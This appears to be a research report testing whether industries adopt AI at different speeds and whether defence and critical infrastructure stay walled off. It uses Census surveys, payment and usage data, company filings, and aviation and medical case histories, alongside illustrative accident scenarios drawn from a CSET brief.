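# How fast AI spreads from industry to industry, and whether defence and critical infrastructure will stay walled off

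## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) reaches some industries sooner than others. By 2021 companies were using software that learns from data to rank newsfeeds, target advertisements and recognise speech, but were using it much less for driving. An error in a newsfeed does much less harm than an error in a power station, so the order in which industries adopt AI, and whether some keep it out, will affect how many people AI failures hurt.

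Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, put the matter in a few lines of a policy brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Zachary Arnold was a research fellow there and Helen Toner its director of strategy. Most of their brief concerns how AI fails. The short passage on how AI spreads holds three claims:

1. Industries adopt AI at different speeds (the uneven-speed claim).
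2. A few sensitive sectors "may remain 'walled off' for some time" (the wall claim).
3. Strong incentives will eventually make AI pervasive anyway (the pervasiveness claim).

Arnold and Toner offer little support for these claims, which is reasonable because their brief is about something else. For the wall claim they cite only Will Hunt's 2020 study of aviation, and one industry cannot show much about the others. For the pervasiveness claim they rely on competitive pressure and on a comparison with electricity and the internet. They note that Edison received his light-bulb patent in 1880, but half of American homes did not have electricity until 1925.

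The wording is also very hard to refute, because Arnold and Toner name no walled-off sector and give no date. Anyone who wants to test the passage has to make it more specific. Their fictional disasters take place in missile defence, a chemical works, an airliner and an electric utility, often with AI in direct control of the equipment, and they describe the technology involved as existing or likely to exist soon. They probably did not expect many sectors to be walled off, or for long.

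### Adoption, diffusion and walls

Adoption is when a person, firm or agency decides to use AI. Diffusion is the wider process in which adoption spreads across an industry or economy, and organisations, laws and habits change with it. The distinction comes from an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The essay argues that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity.

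Diffusion can lag far behind adoption. The essay cites a survey finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most of them used it so seldom that it came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Electric power in factories had a similar history. Factory owners who bought dynamos in the early years had adopted electricity, but for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, the gains hardly showed in productivity figures. They came when owners rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained people.

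A sensitive sector is one in which a failure can kill people, stop an essential service or weaken national security. Armed forces, power grids, waterworks, airlines and hospitals all qualify. They also do a lot of work that is not sensitive, such as payroll. In this report, a sector is therefore walled off if something keeps AI out of its consequential tasks, even if its payroll office uses a chatbot.

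The barrier may be a law or a certification rule. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, notes that companies may have commercial reasons to hand radiation-safety work to language models, but that guides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) imply that only certified professionals can do certain tasks. The barrier may also be technical. A utility can cut off its operational technology (the computers and networks that run pumps, turbines and other physical equipment) from the outside networks that deliver most AI services. Or the barrier may simply be a choice, which the next manager or minister can reverse.

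A sector can also lack AI because nobody has built a product worth buying, or because its managers have not yet adopted one. This lag is easy to mistake for a wall in a table of adoption rates, but it tends to end when the product improves, whereas a legal bar stays until the law changes.

The Knight essay offers some evidence that high stakes slow the adoption of AI, though the effect depends on the task and not the sector. Its authors had earlier compiled about 50 applications in which organisations use machine learning to predict what individuals will do and make decisions based on those predictions, such as criminal risk scoring and the prediction of child maltreatment. Most used decades-old statistical methods, chiefly regression with a few hand-picked variables. None used transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. They think safety is a major reason, because engineers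 find it hard to anticipate how a complex model will behave in every condition it may meet. If they are right, AI will spread more slowly in high-stakes tasks than in other tasks within the same industry. However, their list covers only decisions about people, so it doesn't show how AI is used to run power plants or warships.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order defines the new term as covering the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI. The NRC's web page *Super Intelligence* (2026) already follows the order. "SI" in a federal document about a power plant may therefore refer to ordinary machine learning.

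### Accidents, misuse and three kinds of failure

An AI accident is unintended harm from an AI system's failure. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. Arnold and Toner give a swarm of attacking drones as an example of misuse, and false arrests by police who relied on mistaken facial recognition as an example of accidents.

Intention separates misuse from accident, though people often confuse intention with blame. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant places negligent but unintended harm somewhere between accident and misuse. Another replies that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Under the second usage, which is more practical for counting, negligent harm is still an accident if nobody intended it.

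Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object that both words direct attention to the last step in the causal chain. Their example is the Uber test car that killed a woman in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that it had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, and that engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this kind of risk structural because it comes from the incentives around a system. The crash is still an accident by the definition above, but an inspector who examined only the vision software would have missed its cause.

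In one of Arnold and Toner's own scenarios, insurgents paint patterns on school buses that an Air Force targeting system mistakes for enemy markings, and analysts order strikes on the buses. This case belongs with attacks because the insurgents intended the outcome, even though the Air Force did not.

Arnold and Toner sort failures into those of robustness, specification and assurance. ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*, the summary of a conference session, credits this scheme to Ortega and colleagues (2018). Robustness, as CSET defines it in a companion series, means that a system stays within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings. Specification means that its behaviour matches what the designer intended. Assurance means that human operators can analyse and understand it; Arnold and Toner add that operators must be able to monitor and control it while it runs.

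Arnold and Toner illustrate a failure of robustness with an invented utility, Enercorp. Its software, OptiVolt, starts and stops power stations based on minute-by-minute profit predictions. An engineer at the grid operator accidentally puts simulated data showing a huge oversupply of electricity into a public feed. Within seconds, OptiVolt shuts down several large plants, blacking out a region.

Enercorp then fixes the data problem, but the new version has a failure of specification because nobody included wear and tear in its objective. During a long heat wave, it ramps the turbines up and down to profit from high prices. It earns a fortune, but in the fifth week dozens of turbines break.

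The example for assurance is an ambulance system in New York that suddenly starts sending emergency calls from all over the city to a few hospitals in Queens. The human dispatchers watching it notice the odd pattern but don't intervene, because the software's strange decisions have always turned out well before.

Comparing accidents between sectors also requires knowing how much AI each sector uses. Exposure is that amount, measured in hours, miles, patients or plant-years, and the accident rate is the number of accidents per unit of exposure. If engineers halve the rate while use grows fivefold, there will still be two and a half times as many accidents.

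### Four levels of use

Four levels are enough to describe how close AI comes to a sector's core operation. This is more useful than asking whether a sector uses AI at all, since nearly every sector does somewhere. The levels are meant for comparing sectors and have no official standing, but the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023) has a similar scale for nuclear plants.

| Level | What AI does | Example at an electricity company | Nearest NRC level |
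|---|---|---|---|
| Office use | Writes, searches, codes or handles administration, with no direct part in the core operation | A clerk drafts letters to customers with a chatbot | Insight |
| Advisory use | Recommends an operational action; a person decides | A model proposes which stations to start tomorrow; a dispatcher chooses | Insight, or collaboration if plant safety, security or control is at stake |
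| Supervised control | Acts on the operation while a person watches and can intervene | Software charges and discharges a large battery while an operator watches | Operation |
| Autonomous control | Acts without a person approving or watching each action | OptiVolt starts and stops stations by itself | Fully autonomous |

The one inexact match is the NRC's "insight" level. It covers operational guidance as well as office work, provided that neither affects plant safety, security or control, but the table counts operational guidance as advisory use.

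Another invented company, more careful than Enercorp, owns gas-fired stations, a battery and a nuclear reactor. Its clerks use chatbots every day. Its dispatchers receive a model's recommendations each morning and sometimes ignore them. The battery runs under supervised control. Management lets AI search the reactor's maintenance records but keeps it out of the control system. A researcher who asked only whether the company uses AI would call it open, while one who asked only whether AI controls the reactor would call it walled off.

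The reactor also shows why one should ask what a wall consists of, because here it is partly regulation and partly the company's own decision. American nuclear rules contain no general bar on AI. The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and reported in October 2024 that the existing framework was generally sufficient to accommodate AI, though more guidance might help in some areas. The careful company would face closer scrutiny as it moved up the ladder, because the NRC expects that higher levels of autonomy may require it.

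Power stations have run for decades on automatic controls, most of which are not AI. The NRC's strategic plan separates automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote in advance, from autonomy, where training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. A reactor protection system that trips when a reading passes a fixed limit is automation. Anyone who counted such systems as AI would wrongly conclude that AI entered nuclear plants decades ago.

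The other complication is that advisory use and supervised control both depend on a person exercising judgment. In Arnold and Toner's chemical-plant scenario, the software keeps showing "safe" after a windstorm has damaged the sensors, and the operators leave the vents open, as they have learned to do. If operators always accept the advice, advisory use differs little from control in practice.

### What would count for or against each claim

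The uneven-speed claim is the easiest to test. The test is to ask many industries the same question at the same time, then repeat it to see whether the gaps persist. If the gaps closed within a few years, or disappeared when comparing firms of the same size, that would count against the claim. The results also depend on how firms are counted. Suppose one firm in an industry has 910 workers and uses AI, while the other nine have ten workers each and do not. The firm-weighted rate, which is the share of firms using AI, is 10%. The employment-weighted rate, which weights each firm by its number of workers, is 91%. It would be unremarkable if some industries were simply quicker than others, since that has been true of most technologies. The claim bears on accidents if the sensitive sectors are the slow ones, and if they are slow at the levels where AI affects operations.

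The best evidence for the wall claim would be a sector where office use of AI is common, AI is absent from the consequential tasks, and an identifiable rule, certificate, network gap or policy keeps it out. The evidence is stronger if AI already does comparable work in a less sensitive industry, since that rules out mere lag. Routine AI control of a core operation, whether supervised or autonomous, would count heavily against the claim. Routine AI advice on decisions such as whom to strike or which lines to disconnect would also count against it, but less heavily, because a person still decides. Contracts, pilots and press releases should count for little in either direction. Armed forces keep secrets, so a lack of public reports is weak evidence of a wall in defence. The claim's "some time" can be measured from July 2021, a little over five years ago, so a wall that still stands has lasted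 at least that long.

The pervasiveness claim has no deadline, and it is far too early to call it false by the standard of electric light, which took 45 years to reach half of American homes. But barriers to adoption that fall because competitors or adversaries have moved first would already be evidence for it. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote, expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and their speed put American forces at a disadvantage.

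Evidence against Arnold and Toner's claim would be barriers that hold even though AI has become cheap and capable and rivals are using it, or organisations that adopt AI for core tasks and later remove it. Such removals may be rare even where people regret the adoption. Irreversibility means that a sector cannot go back to its old methods once it depends on AI. Arnold and Toner point to COBOL, a programming language from 1960 that airlines, stock exchanges and federal agencies still relied on in 2021. The Knight essay predicts that diffusion will stay slow in high-consequence tasks. That is compatible with Arnold and Toner's "eventually", so a slow decade would not settle which view is right. A sensitive sector that went from office use to autonomous control in a few years would count against the Knight essay.

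## How fast each industry is adopting AI: surveys, usage logs and company filings

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the best place to test whether industries adopt AI at different speeds, because it has asked businesses across industries about AI since September 2023. The Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million businesses in six panels. Each panel reports every 12 weeks for a year, and new results appear every two weeks. The sample consists of private employers outside farming, so it excludes the armed forces.

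*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of about 10% for the winter of 2025–26, when the bureau added a longer set of questions on AI. About 117,000 businesses responded, which is a lot for a survey of this kind, but nobody knows whether the businesses that didn't respond use AI at the same rate.

### Which industries lead

In the autumn of 2023, 3.8% of American businesses used AI to produce goods or services, according to the Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023). In the information sector, which includes software and publishing, 13.8% did. Fortune (2024) reported that the share in early 2024 ranged from 1.4% in construction and agriculture to 18.1% in information technology.

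Rates are much higher now, partly because the bureau has changed its question, but the same kinds of industry still have the highest and lowest rates. Most of the figures in the table come from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note by a Federal Reserve Board staff member. The workers' column draws on the Real-Time Population Survey, in which individuals report whether they use generative AI for their jobs.

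| Sector | Firms using AI in any business function, late 2025 | Workers using generative AI for their jobs, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 70% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 33% | 62% |
| Finance and insurance | 30% | 63% |
| Real estate, rental and leasing | 24% | 58% |
| Health care and social assistance | 20% | – |
| All sectors | 18% | 41% |
| Retail trade | 14% (spring 2026) | – |
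| Wholesale trade | 13% | 48% |
| Manufacturing | 12% | 40% |
| Accommodation and food services | 8% | 21% |

The two manufacturing figures follow from the growth rates in Allen's note. The retail figure comes from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The health care figure is an average of four surveys tabulated in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page where the health-care consultancy Kent Applied reprints each Census release. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* uses the national data to rank transportation near the bottom, with construction and agriculture.

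Health care businesses use AI slightly more than American businesses in general, which is surprising for a sensitive sector. In the two weeks to 4 October 2026, 27.6% of them used it, compared with 24.6% of all businesses. The sector is varied, since it includes child care and other social assistance, and Kent Applied finds that nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care. Still, the danger of the work evidently does not stop these businesses from using AI for some tasks.

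### Two changes of wording

Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks. It chose those words to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails. It now asks about use "in any of its business functions", which includes such tasks.

The reported rate for all firms immediately rose from about 10% to 18%, but the size of the jump varied by industry. Allen puts the relative increase at 47% for professional services (from about 23% to 33%) and 159% for manufacturing (from about 5% to 12%). Most of the jump in manufacturing came from the bureau starting to count AI use in manufacturers' offices, so joining the two series would wrongly suggest that manufacturers had suddenly begun to catch up.

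The break makes growth harder to measure, but it offers a rough way to tell office use from use in an industry's core work. About six in ten of the manufacturers that use AI show up only under the broader wording, presumably because they use it for correspondence, sales or planning rather than on the production line. The same inference doesn't work for law firms, because documents are their product. The manufacturing figure also slightly overstates how many firms use AI only outside production, because a few will have adopted it for production in the weeks between the two questions.

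The bureau changed its questionnaire's wording again on 19 October 2026, following the presidential order on "super intelligence". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that businesses must now say whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a bracketed reminder that this used to be called AI. The form also has a new list of examples, such as SI-powered forecasting and virtual SI agents for customer service.

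The rate for all businesses slipped from 24.6% to 24.2% in the first survey with the new name, then rose to 25.0% in the next. The rate for health care fell three points, then recovered slightly to 25.3%. It had fallen as far between two surveys under the old name in early 2026, so the new name may not have caused the drop. Comparisons are safest if they end at 4 October 2026.

### Why estimates for late 2025 run from 18% to 78%

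Three American surveys produced very different figures for AI use at the end of 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI. The Real-Time Population Survey found that 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which questions executives, found that firms employing 78% of the workforce used AI. Allen compares the three and thinks the biggest reason they differ is that they sample and count different things.

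His main point is that large firms use AI the most and employ most workers, so the employment-weighted adoption rate must be higher than the firm-weighted one. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of the total and employ 56% of workers.

That is true, but weighting accounts for only 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%. The Census Bureau has since published its own employment-weighted rate in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), and it is 32%. The Atlanta Fed's rate was already 69% before weighting. Its sample contains more large firms than the Census sample, but this explains little of the gap either. If the executives' firms had used AI at the rates that Willison tabulates from the Census data for firms of each size in October 2026, almost a year later, only about 30% would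 have said yes.

Most of the gap must come from differences in the questions and in who answers them. The Atlanta Fed showed executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning, so a factory with a few robots could count as using AI even if nobody there had used a chatbot. When the Atlanta Fed counted only large language models, the employment-weighted rate fell to 54%. The Census question is vaguer, and Allen suspects respondents still take it to mean substantial use. About one in ten say they don't know. Executives probably know more about their firms, but they may also feel they are supposed to be using AI.

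The workers' figure of 41% is also hard to reconcile with the Census data. In answer to the Census Bureau's supplementary questions, firms with 41% of all employment said their workers used AI for some task. If 41% of workers use generative AI, and some of their colleagues don't, their employers must account for well over 41% of employment. The Census survey leaves out government employees and the self-employed, which may explain some of the gap. But many employers also seem not to know that their staff use AI.

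The number of accidents depends on how much people use AI, and the survey figures for this are more modest than those for adoption. In the week before the November 2025 survey, 35% of workers had used generative AI at least once, but only 12% had used it every day. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69% used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

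Surveys of unusual groups can produce even higher numbers. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports the answers of 2,473 small-business owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs programme for entrepreneurs. Of these, 86% used AI, but only 18% of the users had fully integrated it into their core operations. Because the survey covered only the programme's alumni, the 86% isn't comparable with the Census Bureau's figure for small firms, which is under 25%.

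### What adopters use it for

Businesses that answer yes to the Census question usually use AI in only a few business functions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57% of AI-using firms had it in three or fewer of the 15 functions listed in the bureau's supplement. The most common were sales and marketing (52% of users), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Among firms whose workers used generative AI, Bonney and colleagues found that 85% reported using it for writing or editing, 50% for finding information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents.

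Businesses were least likely to use AI in production, distribution and sourcing, the functions where a mistake can most easily injure somebody or interrupt supply. So far, then, AI has spread fastest where its errors do the least physical damage, both across functions within firms and across industries.

In the same national data, however, 16% of AI-using businesses said that AI had replaced existing software or equipment, compared with 10% that said it had replaced a task done by employees. The supplement did not record what kind of software or equipment AI had replaced, which matters because replacing a monitoring system may be riskier than replacing a spreadsheet.

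Government workers seem to follow the same pattern as office workers elsewhere. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,362 of them in Britain, the United States, South Africa and seven European Union countries. The paper came out in November 2026, but the answers date from March 2025, when 74% had used some form of AI at work and 68% had used generative AI. Far fewer said their organisation had adopted AI, at 36% in Britain, 32% in the United States and 19% in the EU countries.

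The survey's closest category to a sensitive sector is public safety and security. In the United States, 59% of people in this category used AI, but only 27% said that their organisation had adopted it. Even if a ministry or police force has decided against AI, half its staff may already use it. Across all professions, most generative AI users wrote emails with it, and they used it least for dealing directly with the public.

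These figures are very uncertain. Respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and Esnaashari and colleagues say that the sample does not represent the public workforce. Some groups were also tiny. Infrastructure and transport workers made up 3% of the British sample, or about 30 people. The questionnaire also asked about "decision-support AI", but the paper's definition refers to medical decisions, so it is unclear how a transport planner would have understood the question.

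### Card payments, chat logs and annual reports

Surveys depend on what people know and are willing to admit, so it helps to look at records of what they did.

Ramp provides payment cards and bill payment to over 50,000 businesses and can see which of them buy AI services. It counts a client as an adopter if the client paid an AI company any amount during the period. More than half of its clients did so in September 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The post refers to more than half of "all businesses", but the figure covers only Ramp's clients. Firms that choose a financial technology start-up for their payments are probably more open to new software than most. The Census rate for the same month was below 25%.

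The information sector ranks first in Ramp's data, with finance close behind, followed by manufacturing, retail, health care, construction, and accommodation and food. The top and bottom match the Census Bureau's ranking, but manufacturing and health care are swapped. One possible reason is that Ramp misses free tools and AI features inside other software, such as a clinic's records system that now drafts letters. Ramp's adoption rate also counts a company with a single subscription the same as one that has rebuilt its operations around AI.

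Anthropic can also analyse conversations with its own Claude models. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* for September 2025 (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) used a model to sort a sample of a million conversations by type of work, based on the US government's catalogue of occupational tasks. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 36% of the conversations. Over eight months, education's share rose from 9% to 12% and science's from 6% to 7%, while the share for business and financial operations fell from 6% to 3%.

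These are shares of a fast-growing total, so a falling share doesn't mean that financiers were using Claude less. They also describe tasks, not employers, so programmers at a power company and a games studio are counted the same way. The District of Columbia had the highest use per head in the United States, with a share of use 3.8 times its share of the population, but the index doesn't separate Pentagon officials from lobbyists. It also leaves out any use of competitors' models.

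Appel and colleagues also looked at businesses that connect Claude to their own software. In 77% of this use the business handed over a whole task, compared with about half of ordinary conversations. They call this automation, and the term covers a program that sends Claude a thousand invoices to classify, even though it doesn't operate machinery as automation in a power station does. They suggest that firms with complicated operations may be held up by having to collect and organise the information a model needs, which can require expensive work on old data systems. This would slow down a utility with decades of maintenance records on paper even if no regulator objected.

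The most useful source on utilities and transport is *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), which covers large listed American companies. The researchers took the annual reports that these companies filed with the securities regulator from 2016 to 2025, pulled out the paragraphs that mentioned AI, and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, score each company from 1 to 5. A 1 means no evidence of current use, even if the company mentions AI as a risk. A 3 means AI is part of particular products or processes. A 4 means the company uses AI in production and expects a financial result from it, and a 5 means AI is central to its strategy and embedded across its operations.

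In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and 10% scored 4, up from a combined 5% in 2022. Two thirds of the companies that scored 5 were in technology.

| Industry group, 2025 | No evidence of current use (score 1) | In production or deeply embedded (score 4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Software and services | 0% | 77% |
| Commercial and professional services | 7% | 36% |
| Health care equipment and services | 6% | 31% |
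| Diversified financial firms | 2% | 29% |
| Transportation | 15% | 23% |
| Energy | 55% | 9% |
| Banks | 8% | 8% |
| Capital goods | 24% | 6% |
| Utilities | 48% | 3% |
| Materials | 37% | 0% |

The percentages for utilities imply 31 companies. Fifteen gave no sign of using AI, one scored 4 and none scored 5. Transportation scored considerably higher, but it has only 13 companies. One example is FedEx, which scored 4 in 2024 partly for testing driverless vehicles and AI-guided sorting robots. Capital goods includes makers of aircraft and weapons, but their scores are weak evidence of how soldiers use AI, since a company can sell an AI-guided drone and run its own factory much as before.

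The scores depend on what companies choose to report, so they are an imperfect measure of how much AI each company uses. A utility that let AI run part of its network, but didn't mention savings or revenue, would get a 3 at best. Technology companies have a strong incentive to talk about AI because they sell it, and some of their high scores reflect products more than internal use. The law forbids materially false statements in these reports, which should discourage boasting, but a company can leave out a minor use of AI, so its silence doesn't prove that it isn't using any.

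Yu and colleagues compared their average score for each industry with the other data and found a correlation of 0.76 with the old Census question and 0.87 with Ramp's figures for 2025. These correlations are good evidence that the industries are in roughly the right order. They don't confirm the 3% figure for utilities, which leaves out public power companies and municipal waterworks because they have no listed shares.

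### Are the slow industries catching up?

Adoption figures are comparable only when they come from the same wording of the Census question. Under the old wording, the share of all firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, from under 6% to almost 10%. Finance started higher and grew faster, by 127%, from about 7% to 17%. Median growth across the five large sectors Allen follows was 76%.

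Responses to the question wording in use until October 2026 again show little sign of convergence. The Census Bureau found no statistically significant change in information or finance between December 2025 and the survey that closed on 3 May 2026, when 39.7% of information businesses, 33.9% of finance businesses and about 14% of retailers were using AI. About 42% of information businesses and 17% of retailers expected to be using it within six months, which would leave the gap between them almost unchanged at around 25 points. However, individual readings for a sector vary considerably. Yu and colleagues, for example, quote 45% for information in late March.

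Health care has the longest run of figures under this wording. In Kent Applied's table, its 12-week average AI adoption rate rose from 20.7% in the first surveys to 25.0% in the last ones before the name changed, an increase of 21%. The average for all businesses rose by 30%, from about 18% to 23%. Health care's lead therefore shrank from 2.9 percentage points to 1.8.

In the workers' survey, the share of workers using generative AI rose by between 14 and 15 percentage points in both manufacturing and finance in the year to November 2025. Manufacturing started at 25% and finance at roughly 48%, so the gap stayed at about 23 points. In relative terms, use in manufacturing grew by 58%, about twice as fast as in finance, so manufacturing is catching up when measured by ratio but not by difference. For accidents, the difference is probably the better guide, because it corresponds to the number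 of people using the technology.

Among small businesses, some of the slower adopters are starting to use AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that, among the Goldman Sachs alumni, firms selling products were more likely than service firms to have started using AI within the past year. The product firms also used it less often and less deeply, as one would expect of newcomers.

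Businesses have become better at forecasting their own AI use, so their plans carry some weight. TechInformed, a trade publication, describes a July 2026 working paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared the plans businesses gave the Census Bureau with what they reported six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share of firms using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by only 14%. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. AI use in finance and professional services, which lead in adoption, still grew faster than firms there had predicted.

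Nearly every industry is using more AI, and their ranking by adoption has changed very little in three years. The claim that industries adopt AI at different speeds holds up well. The slow industries may still close the gap once the fast ones have few firms left that don't use AI, but in late 2025 and 2026 they had not consistently started to.

### Size, desk work or regulation

Large firms adopt AI more than small ones, but differences in firm size explain only a small part of the gap between industries. In the Census data to October 2026, Willison finds an adoption rate of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and between 21% and 24% for every size class below 50, a ratio of about two. The ratio between information and accommodation was more than four. The FRED Blog likewise concludes from Ramp's data that industry matters much more than size.

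A fairer test compares firms of the same size. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports rates of 50% to 60%. The rate for all firms with 250 employees or more was 37% in spring 2026. The leading industries therefore lead among big firms as well. (A poster of the paper prints 51%, 54% and 52% for the three sectors without mentioning size. These are almost certainly the rates for very large firms, since they are far above the sectors' overall rates.)

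The share of desk work fits the data much better. The leading industries produce text, code and analysis, which language models also produce. *Who Adopts AI?*, a study of Danish firms, found that large firms and those with good digital infrastructure were more likely to adopt AI in general. Firms with many science and engineering graduates tended to adopt older kinds of AI such as machine learning, while those with many other graduates tended to adopt generative AI. Warehouses employ fewer graduates of both kinds than insurance offices do.

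Regulation doesn't explain these figures well. Finance and health care are among the most heavily regulated industries, yet both are above average. Restaurants and hotels, which don't need permission to use a chatbot, are at the bottom. Utilities score very low in the company filings, but so do materials producers, which aren't regulated like utilities. North Carolina businesses with no plans for AI most often said that it wasn't applicable to them. The next most common reason was not knowing what it could do. The NC Department of Commerce concludes that awareness and relevance are bigger obstacles than cost or technical readiness. These businesses are lagging, in the sense that a better product or sales pitch might change their minds.

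Regulation may still limit adoption, most likely when somebody wants AI to operate a reactor or fly an aeroplane, but no source here measures such uses. The Census question, for example, does not separate office use from the control of equipment. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, argues that firm-level statistics generally have this fault, because a firm may have dozens of AI applications with different purposes and a single yes or no hides the differences between them. He proposes counting applications instead, and points to the inventory in which US federal agencies list 3,611 of them.

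Testing the claim that defence and critical infrastructure will stay walled off requires a count of that kind, which must also record whether each application advises a person or acts by itself. Without it, the cross-industry figures can show that a utility or a hospital uses AI, but not how deeply AI reaches into its operations. They cannot show whether armed forces use AI at all.

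## Why safety-critical industries delay: case histories from aviation and medicine

Companies need a regulator's approval to sell many aviation and medical products, so there are records of which AI applications regulators have allowed and for which tasks. Surveys of whole industries lack that detail. American regulators have authorised about 1,600 AI medical devices, but machine learning is hardly used in cockpits.

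### Six reasons for delay

Every time an aircraft clears a runway at Heathrow, an air traffic controller has to notice and tell the next pilot that the runway is free. Andy Taylor, a controller there, wanted a computer vision system to do this so that his colleagues could pay attention to the rest of the airport. He was leading the project for NATS, Britain's air traffic control provider. Will Hunt, whose study of aviation Arnold and Toner cite, described it in Fortune (2020). The task is simple and repetitive, but it illustrates several reasons why dangerous industries adopt AI late.

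Engineers can't test a vision model on every picture its camera might take, and even a slight change, such as glare or snow, may change the model's output.

Hunt explains that regulators certify aircraft by a logic-based method in which engineers consider every possible input and output. This works for software with a limited number of states, but many AI models have almost unlimited possible outcomes. Taylor told Hunt that he had no requirement to cite, so NATS had to argue from scratch that the system was safe.

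Dangerous failures are also too rare to supply much data. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a system fails dangerously less than once in ten million flight hours. If failures occur at random, the system has to run for about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, because a system that failed once in ten million hours would have only a 5% chance (e⁻³) of lasting that long. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need ten years. If engineers retrained the model in the meantime, they might have to start counting hours again.

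In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software can drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data for the next version. This took them more than two decades because safety limited how far they could scale up each round.

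Sensitive industries also replace equipment slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising. Slow replacement delays the adoption of AI, but once a model is in place, it may also keep that model in use long after its flaws are known. Arnold and Toner warn that people could still be using the machine-learning models of 2020 decades later.

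Liability encourages professionals to keep using familiar methods. A doctor who follows standard practice has a defence if the patient dies, but one who relied on a new program may have to justify that choice in court. Narayanan and Kapoor list malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation among the overlapping guardrails in medicine.

Finally, the organisation that adopts AI may suffer from its failures. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. A crash is fairly easy to trace to a faulty product, and it hurts the company's reputation at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds do, so the companies that run them have less to fear.

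Certification is the only one of the six causes of delay that can bar AI outright. The others make adoption slow, expensive or unattractive, and they weaken as test methods improve and old equipment wears out.

### Hunt's study of aviation

Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020) examined whether competition was pushing the aviation industry to adopt AI at the expense of safety. According to Gupta's *Research summary* (2020), the report drew on interviews with practitioners and an analysis of the automation then in use.

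Hunt found little evidence that competition would overwhelm safety in aviation, and some signs of a gentle race towards higher standards. Competition could have pushed companies to adopt AI quickly, because airlines have very thin profit margins and face volatile fuel prices and demand, and air traffic controllers collect large amounts of structured data that a model could learn from. Aviation is also more exposed to competition than nuclear power, another industry with strict safety requirements. Yet companies were using automation only to predict maintenance needs, plan routes and support decisions. They had tested some systems for landing in poor visibility, but had not handed over full control of a flight.

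One reason for delay was fear of accidents. Gupta mentions the fines, lost contracts and lasting damage to reputation that followed the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Airlines also discourage competition over safety, because doubts about one aircraft make passengers nervous about flying in general. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, many airlines objected and Airbus withdrew it. The other reasons were regulatory. Certification takes so long that investments pay off late, and companies didn't want to build products that might not comply with future rules for AI. Hunt therefore argued that new regulation would speed up adoption. He expected it to take "years or even decades" unless regulators received more resources.

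His evidence is limited because the people he interviewed had an interest in describing their industry as careful, and regulators had certified the 737 MAX before it crashed. The industry's caution also seems to come more from regulation than from the nature of flying. Narayanan and Kapoor list early twentieth-century aviation among the industries that raced to the bottom on safety, and they argue that such races end when regulation makes companies bear the cost of accidents.

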